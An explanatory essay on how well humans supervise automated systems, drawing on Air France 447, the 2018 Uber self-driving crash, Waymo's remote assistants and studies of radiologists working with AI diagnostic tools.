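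The researchers then secretly disabled the system that announced instrument failures and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, and 11 checked the other altimeters, which were working. Even so, 12 of the 16 pilots, including seven of the 11 who had checked, followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

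In the last test, all the airspeed displays were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off. Half the group resolved the problem with no more than two warnings, but the other half had between four and 13. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, pilots spent 20% of the time on thoughts unrelated to the flight, compared with about 7% when flying by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and had more stall warnings (.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills if they mentally follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots, and the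 correlations could also arise because weaker pilots both let their minds wander more and perform worse.

The study also can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them in the same way earlier in their careers. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their control skills had held up, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Doctors and programmers may now face a similar loss of skill.

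### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigator BEA, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying. The captain had implicitly left him in charge, even though the other copilot, who was monitoring, had more than twice as many total flying hours and over five times as many on that type of aircraft.

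Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a control mode called alternate law. This mode lacked the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aeroplane. A wing stalls, losing lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack), and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

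| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Aeroplane and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aeroplane starts rolling to the right | The pilot flying says "I have the controls", steers left and raises the nose |
| About 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly | The monitoring copilot asks "What is that?" |
| 11 seconds | Speed displays are wrong | The monitoring copilot says "we've lost the speeds" and begins reading out system messages |
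| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display recovers; the aeroplane is still climbing | The monitoring copilot has asked for a descent several times; the pilot flying has lowered the nose too little |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds | The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 60 seconds | All three speed displays agree again | The pilot flying continues to raise the nose |
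| 97 seconds | The aeroplane is falling, soon at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end | |

The engines and control surfaces worked throughout, and at first the aeroplane needed little more than gentle corrections to keep its wings level. BEA attributed the sharp initial pull on the controls largely to surprise, but could not establish why the pilot flying kept raising the nose. He may have believed that the aeroplane was going too fast. He may also have been following the flight director, which disappeared and then came back showing a nose-up command. Following it while a stall warning was sounding would be a case of automation bias.

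The automation made the diagnosis difficult. The computers had detected the faulty speed readings, but their messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. The stall warning had no specific visual display to back it up.

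The stall warning also had a fault. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aeroplane was still deep in a stall. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he seems to have responded by pulling up, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning. Kasparov's shepherd would have to know about a quirk like this before the emergency, and BEA found that the pilots' documentation didn't describe how the warning worked.

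The copilots lacked the relevant skill more because they had never acquired it than because they had lost it. They had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small, and had practised stalls only in simulators at around 10,000 feet, knowing that the warning was coming. Their disbelief was not unusual. In earlier incidents that BEA studied, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. Fourteen of Casner's 16 pilots did lower the nose at their first stall warning, but on the 747 that warning shakes the control column in the pilot's hands.

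### Why flying is safe anyway

Accidents like this are very rare. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. Automation can make piloting better as well as duller. Bainbridge herself cited an experiment in which people were better at controlling one simple thing by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator.

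The accident rate doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the pilots, since passenger airlines don't fly without them. Incidents in which speed sensors failed provide some evidence. In the earlier ones that BEA studied, the autopilot always disconnected, so the aeroplane's safety clearly depended on its crew. Those crews never used the prescribed emergency manoeuvre, but they got through without straying far enough from their flight path to alarm the airline, the manufacturer or the regulators.

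Airlines work hard to keep that person competent. The captain of flight 447 had attended eight training sessions and checks in under 14 months, several of them in simulators. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. That exercise produced none of the system messages that filled the screen during the flight, which may be why the copilots didn't recognise the problem. A familiar script also can't startle anyone, so training has to include faults that pilots don't expect, which takes more simulator time and more imagination from the instructor.

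Pilots get less practice from ordinary flying than their logged hours suggest. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had flown 368 hours and made 16 landings, one for every 23 hours. Many airlines let pilots switch off automation to stay in practice, and 11 of the 16 pilots in Casner's study switched off the autopilot for this reason at least sometimes. But most of them kept the flight director on, and Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. They recommend more practice without the flight director, and more practice in navigating and diagnosing faults.

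The second pilot is there to catch the first one's mistakes. This partly worked on flight 447, where the monitoring copilot noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend. BEA judged his instructions imprecise but sufficient for the moment. He then returned to diagnosing the failure, apparently believing that his colleague would correct the flight path. Each A330 pilot has a separate sidestick and cannot easily see what the other is doing with theirs. Crews therefore train in dividing tasks and telling each other what they intend, but BEA found no required training for two copilots flying while the captain rests.

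Incident reports let airlines learn about a fault before it kills anyone. Airbus and Air France had decided to fit a different model of probe because of reports of icing, and the first aeroplane received its new probes on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. The reports revealed less about how crews had reacted. Because the earlier flights had ended safely, nobody had treated the repeated failure to follow the procedure as a danger in itself. People are more likely to give the detail that reports need if they don't fear punishment. BEA leaves questions of blame and liability to the courts. In its findings on flight 447, it criticised the pilots' actions but also their training, the cockpit displays and the supervision of the airline.

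Regulators can observe little of this directly. The BEA counted about 80 inspections a year at Air France for 350,000 flights, and crews generally know how to behave when an inspector is present.

All this is expensive compared with most supervised work. Flight 447 carried three qualified pilots to supervise one aeroplane, a fan-out of one third, whereas businesses that adopt automation usually hope for a fan-out well above one.

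### One pilot at the controls

Airlines would also like to raise that number. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested. Some long flights that now need three pilots could then operate with two.

In a 2025 study, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that such flights, with current cockpits, would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The agency's concerns included fatigue, sleep inertia (the grogginess that follows waking), a lone pilot falling ill, and the loss of a colleague to spot errors.

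Flight 447 offers some evidence both for and against the value of a second pilot. Having two pilots at the controls did not prevent the crash, and at times they interfered with each other. Near the end, both moved their sidesticks at once. But without the monitoring copilot, nobody would have told the pilot flying to descend while there was still time.

The accident also shows that a resting colleague may be able to do little to help. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He had not seen the climb, and his copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. BEA thought he would have needed to ask them what had happened, and there was no time. Better displays might help a returning pilot catch up sooner, but Bainbridge's operators wanted at least 15 minutes to get a feel for a plant that was working normally.

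## Driverless cars, from safety drivers to remote assistants

In autumn 2017 Uber cut the crew of its self-driving test cars from two people to one, a change much like the one airlines now want. Previously, one person had watched the road and taken over in emergencies while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to the person in the driver's seat. Fan-out doubled from half a car per person to one, which let the company run more test cars.

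About five months later, on 18 March 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking down. Since then Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has taken the supervisor out of the car. Its remote assistants sit in offices and answer questions that the cars send.

### The crash in Tempe

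In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensors and cameras. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
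|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classification: vehicle, not in the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still, then travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | |
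| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

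Uber knew that people crossed there. Its safety drivers often encountered them, and they trained with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. The company had therefore trained people to compensate for a deficiency in the machine, which is close to what Kasparov meant by a shepherd. Vasquez had completed the training, which covered the system's limitations, and had travelled this route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor.

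The safety driver was not paying attention to the road. The camera facing her showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that the programme was on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

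Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems and kept Volvo's system on while Uber's software was driving.

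Uber also added the one-second hold deliberately, to prevent violent braking at hazards that weren't there. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited while it checked again or the driver took over. The driver got no signal when the hold began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact. This design reduced the machine's false alarms but left the driver to catch more of its misses.

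Managers rarely watched the video from the cameras facing the safety drivers, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in the 11 months to February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency.

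### Who took the blame

KPBS (2019) reported that a year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The prosecutor's office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family by then, Meyer (2019) reported.

Vasquez's case ended more than five years after the crash. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told him that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made an eventual crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee.

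*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), published before the NTSB's final report, offers a name for this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Early news reports blamed human error. She sees the same pattern in American coverage of Air France 447, which emphasized the pilots' confusion over the other causes BEA had described.

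Elish also gives a case where the operator wasn't blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technician couldn't have known, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident is sudden and well publicised. It also seems to matter whether the operator had a visible chance to prevent the accident.

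The Tempe crash meets both conditions. The police released video of Vasquez looking down, and their chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault. But Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition suggests. She could have seen Herzberg in time, and her main job was to watch the road, so it would be wrong to treat her only as a scapegoat for bad software.

But Vasquez controlled only those few seconds. She couldn't switch the Volvo's automatic braking back on, restore the second employee or rewrite the software. The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal fault, named her failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to address their complacency as contributing causes. Only Vasquez was criminally punished. "Moral crumple zone" is therefore a fair description of her position, even if she deserved some of the punishment.

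It is a less accurate description of what happened to the technology. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and the company closed its operation there. Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Answering a car's questions

According to Elish, Google changed the direction of its self-driving project after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a person at difficult moments. The project became Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

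A Waymo car sends a request when its software classifies a situation as ambiguous. The system assigns the request to an available assistant who is certified for that kind of question. The assistant may only have to check whether the car is empty or clean, or may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and then the assistant waits for a request from another car.

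McNamara (2026), in Waymo's reply to Senator Edward Markey, says that the car remains in control and can reject remote assistants' advice. The software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. Most outputs take effect without an answer, so this is not quite human in the loop, and nobody watches the car continuously, so it is not human on the loop either.

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had written to Waymo and six other companies on 3 February 2026. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026), a public summary of its reply, that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, though some of the 70 handle collisions and other incidents, and the whole fleet is unlikely to be on the road at once.

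About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. McNamara describes classes, simulations and supervised practice, with a separate test for each type of request and recertification every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they complete further training. Assistants in the Philippines need a local driving licence and study American road rules. A US-based team deals with collisions, police officers and towing.

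The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American offices and 250 for the Philippine ones. These delays would matter a great deal to someone steering a car remotely, but an assistant takes seconds to read and answer a question, so another tenth of a second makes little difference. Waymo does have a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. The company told Markey that nobody had used it outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

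Remote assistance avoids much of what went wrong in Tempe. Assistants don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, because they respond to specific questions from the system. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor, and a tired assistant can log out without leaving a car unattended. But Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, reports 12-hour shifts for the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks.

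Even with better working conditions, a remote assistant can help only with problems that the car's software detects. Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg repeatedly without alerting anyone until a fifth of a second before impact, so a remote assistant would have received no question. McNamara similarly says that requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions, which the car must do by itself. A remote assistant can therefore make up for a machine's faults, as Kasparov's shepherd does, only when the machine reports them.

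Waymo reports that over their first 127 million miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. As with airline accident rates, this doesn't show how much the assistants contributed. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that the test should be whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together. That is a sensible test for the public, but to learn what the person adds, outsiders would at least need to know how often cars request help and how often the answer changes what the car does. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

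### How many cars one person can assist

Waymo also kept its planned ratio of assistants to cars confidential, but there is a standard way to estimate such a ratio:

fan-out = (time a machine can run alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

If a robot can run alone for ten minutes and then needs a minute of help, one supervisor can look after 11 robots, helping the other ten while the first runs alone.

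Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and that each answer takes 30 seconds. Each car runs alone for 59.5 minutes between interventions, so fan-out is 59.5/0.5 + 1, or 120 cars per person. The fleet would need 25 people working without pause.

In practice it needs more, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If the cars run into difficulties independently, with one stuck behind a delivery van and another facing a closed road, several requests will sometimes arrive together by chance. In a large fleet these clusters are small compared with the total. On average, 25 cars would need an answer at any moment, and more than 40 would need one only about 0.2% of the time. With 40 people on duty, or one for every 75 cars, a car would hardly ever have to wait.

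A fleet of 30 such cars would need two people to do equally well, or one for every 15 cars. A large operator can therefore employ far fewer assistants per car than a small one, even if its cars are no better. This saving holds only while the requests remain independent.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Traffic lights failed at major junctions. Fortune (2025) reported that videos showed several Waymo cars standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing, and that some cars stopped in the middle of a ride.

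Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), a reprint of Waymo's account, describes a spike in these requests that created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion on streets where police officers were already directing traffic. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

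The staffing example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. If requests become ten times as frequent, each car requests help every six minutes, fan-out falls from 120 to 12, and the fleet needs 250 people. If it has 70, all trained to answer this kind of question, they can give 8,400 answers an hour, fewer than three per car. If the cars can't proceed without an answer, each will drive for five and a half minutes and then wait for about 15. These figures illustrate how a backlog forms but don't estimate what happened in the real power cut, which affected only one of the cities Waymo serves and for which the company hasn't disclosed request rates.

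A few supervisors can serve many machines when faults are independent, because the machines need help at different times. When a fault is shared, they all need help at once, and a larger fleet no longer smooths out the demand. A power cut has this effect because it changes the same thing for every car in the area. Identical software makes it worse, since if one car needs help at a junction, the next car probably will too. A faulty software update could leave cars in every city needing help on the same day. Ordinary taxis may also be slow at a junction where the power is out, but each has a driver to decide when to go, so they don't have to wait for someone else to decide.

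A company can prepare for a shared fault by paying enough people to handle the surge, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. It can also reduce the number of cars. The robotaxi company Zoox says in its reply that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer cars available if necessary (Nalevanko, 2026). Aurora says its trucks will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers. That works well for one truck, but a city in a traffic jam may not have room for hundreds of cars to pull over at once.

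Waymo chose to make its cars less dependent on people. It announced better emergency procedures and a software update that would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The number of successful crossings suggests that many of the confirmations were unnecessary. But it doesn't show how many mistakes the confirmations prevented, which one would need to know before removing them.

### Wrong advice and missing rules

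An assistant can also make a car's behaviour worse. Markey's office cites a March 2026 NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. If the car would otherwise have waited, the assistant's answer was a false override.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is convincing when the car's own sensors detect the danger. McNamara describes a Waymo car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The assurance is much less convincing when the car requests help with something its software can't interpret, because a car that could reliably detect wrong advice wouldn't have needed help.

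An assistant could become the next moral crumple zone. They may see a car's surroundings for only a few seconds, through its cameras, yet their answer stays in the company's logs with their name attached. After the school bus incident, Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence. It also asked whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information and why the car followed the advice, which are questions about Waymo's system rather than the assistant.

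The report found no federal standards for remote assistance as of March 2026. California sets training requirements, which Zoox says it follows, but companies otherwise make many of their own choices. Companies reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Tesla, which gave Markey no figure for its delay, allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 mph. Delay is a more direct danger when staff drive the car than when they only give it advice.

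Senator Edward J. Markey called for federal oversight of remote assistants at the end of March, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. His office announced a forthcoming bill with standards for where assistants work, their qualifications, the delay in their connection and what companies must report. The announcement didn't include a minimum number of assistants or a plan for sudden surges in requests, although cars had stopped in San Francisco three months earlier for lack of answers from assistants.

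## Medical imaging and endoscopy

What a person adds is easier to measure in medical imaging than in cockpits or robotaxis. Researchers can give the same scan to a doctor, a program, and a doctor who sees the program's output, then compare the results. But many studies don't test the program alone, so although they can show that it helps doctors, they can't show that adding a doctor improves on the program's own results.

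### When the pair beats both partners

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from many fields, the same ones that Mishra and colleagues cite. It included only experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and it compared the combination with whichever had done better alone. This is a demanding standard, because an employer has to choose between the person and the machine before knowing which will do better. To put different tasks on one scale, the paper divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result, Hedges' *g*, is 0.5 when the combination scores half a standard deviation higher and negative when it scores lower.

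Combinations of people and software performed worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23), but much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). A hospital that tests its doctors only with and without software will therefore often see an improvement, even if the software alone would have done better still.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors it made. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help,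 so they would have done better to accept all its suggestions.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If they are right, this is a problem for the shepherd prediction, because organisations have most reason to automate where the machine is better than their staff, and in those cases a reviewer tends to make results worse.

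Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that average accuracy can undervalue a doctor who prevents a few disastrous mistakes. The experiments also covered a narrow range of arrangements. In more than 95% of the experiments, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Those three showed a gain, but with so few results it could easily have been chance.

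More recent AI has not changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a self-updating version of the meta-analysis, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of person and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Arrangements that divided the work between person and AI did better than those that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, since those arrangements may also have differed in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

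Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, that the original meta-analysis underrates what people can learn. They found that a typical participant in its 74 papers had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten papers included any such feedback. When the AI explained its output but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), although the range of plausible values included zero. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result.

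If Berger and colleagues are right, we can learn little from the experiments about a shepherd, who is supposed to know the machine well. But it also matters whether the job provides feedback, as chess did. Most chest diseases have no definitive test other than the scan itself, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients whose scans worried them, so a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a finding may never learn of the mistake.

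### Radiologists with a chest X-ray program

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from Stanford University's hospitals. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. Participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

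The program, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave the probability that a patient had each condition. Each radiologist worked in four settings: with the X-ray alone, with the program's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the program had. Some radiologists read different patients' X-rays in each setting. Others read the same patients' X-rays again, some of them after a gap of at least two weeks, to show how the program's output changed a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray.

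The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with that panel, which could be wrong. The specialists had also seen the clinical histories, which if anything put the program at a disadvantage.

The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best possible statistical combination of a radiologist's estimate and the program's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But when the radiologists saw the program's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those probabilities without becoming more accurate on average. They also worked slightly more slowly with the program than without it. Seeing the clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the panel's verdict.

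The average was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The program helped when it gave a probability close to zero, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when it gave a mid-range probability, and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. Write the radiologist's opinion as odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Let *R* be the strength of the program's evidence, meaning how many times likelier its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Then

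log(final odds) = *w* × log *R* + *v* × log(own odds)

An ideal reasoner would set both weights to 1 and account for what they already knew when calculating *R*. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the program's evidence far less weight (*w* = 0.26) than their own (*v* = 0.88). The radiologists also treated the two opinions as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

Ignoring good advice should only waste it, but treating it as independent of what one already knows can make a decision worse. In an invented example, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%. The program gives a middling probability that, taken alone, would multiply the odds of disease by four (an *R* of 4). But the program is responding to the same shadow, and would usually have given a higher figure if the shadow were serious. For someone who has already considered the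 shadow, the prediction is slightly reassuring, with an *R* of 0.8, and the chance of disease should fall to about 17%. With an *R* of 4 and the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist instead raises it to about 30%, which is the wrong direction even though the radiologist has underused the program. The researchers estimate that the program's evidence pointed the wrong way like this in 22.5% of readings.

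### Dividing the scans

If radiologists can't combine the program's prediction with their own judgment well, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out who should read each X-ray, given the prediction, the value of the radiologist's time and the cost of a missed diagnosis.

When the program gave a probability near zero, radiologists who saw it did better than those who didn't, but the program alone did better still and took none of their time, so it should read those X-rays. When it gave a middling probability, radiologists were more accurate than the program, and they were less accurate when they saw its prediction, so they should read those X-rays without it. Having a radiologist read with the prediction was the best choice for only a few X-rays.

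For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, a radiologist would still read the X-rays of about half the patients, most of them unaided, even if a missed diagnosis were extremely expensive. Dividing the cases to get the fewest costly mistakes also saved nearly half the radiologists' time. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the program would decide almost every case.

This is the selective checking that the arithmetic in the first section supported, and the program's output shows where its errors are likely to be. It requires less of the person than Kasparov's version, because somebody analyses the program's faults once and the radiologist only has to read X-rays well.

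But nobody has tried this division of work with real patients. The calculation handles one condition at a time, and an X-ray that is plainly clear of one disease may show another. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were receiving only scans that were difficult for the program. The division is best only for people who combine the program's output with their own judgment as badly as these radiologists did. They had seen 50 examples of the output beforehand but had not worked with the program for long. With better training, more scans would be worth having read by a radiologist and the program together.

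### When the suggestion is wrong

Agarwal's radiologists gave the program too little weight, but in other experiments doctors have followed software's advice even when it was obviously wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

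| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, if 70% of suggestions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the first two, weighted by the shares of right and wrong suggestions in the 40 later mammograms. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the most experienced group would have done better, though only slightly. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones gave the correct grade less than half the time.

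Diagnostic Imaging notes that nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may simply have been harder. In a later pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers working alone typically caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but only 39% when they could see that the AI had marked nothing. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at those images slightly less thoroughly with the AI.

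False alarms from the AI did no such damage. When the AI wrongly marked the scans of healthy women, readers were right 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. The researchers suggest that software makers should focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark but are unlikely to search where there is no mark. That is plausible, but the test was small, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than would be acceptable in a clinic. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were also more easily misled than their senior colleagues when the suggested grade was too high, so beginners may dismiss false alarms less readily.

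Agarwal's radiologists trusted a machine too little, and Dratsch's trusted one too much. The two findings are compatible, because a person can give a program too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. The experiments also presented results differently. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single grade after ten correct ones in a row, while Agarwal's saw probabilities. Dratsch has suggested that showing probabilities could reduce automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America. He also recommends teaching users how the system reaches its results and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. But probabilities alone did not make Agarwal's radiologists more accurate, and general advice to trust the machine less would have made some of them worse.

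Accountability can also push doctors to agree with an AI, because agreeing may feel safer than overruling it. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong will have to defend that choice.

### The Swedish screening trial

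The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) provides the best evidence that software can improve a real service. In traditional Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to either traditional screening or screening in which an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, one radiologist then read the lower-risk scans and two read the higher-risk ones. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

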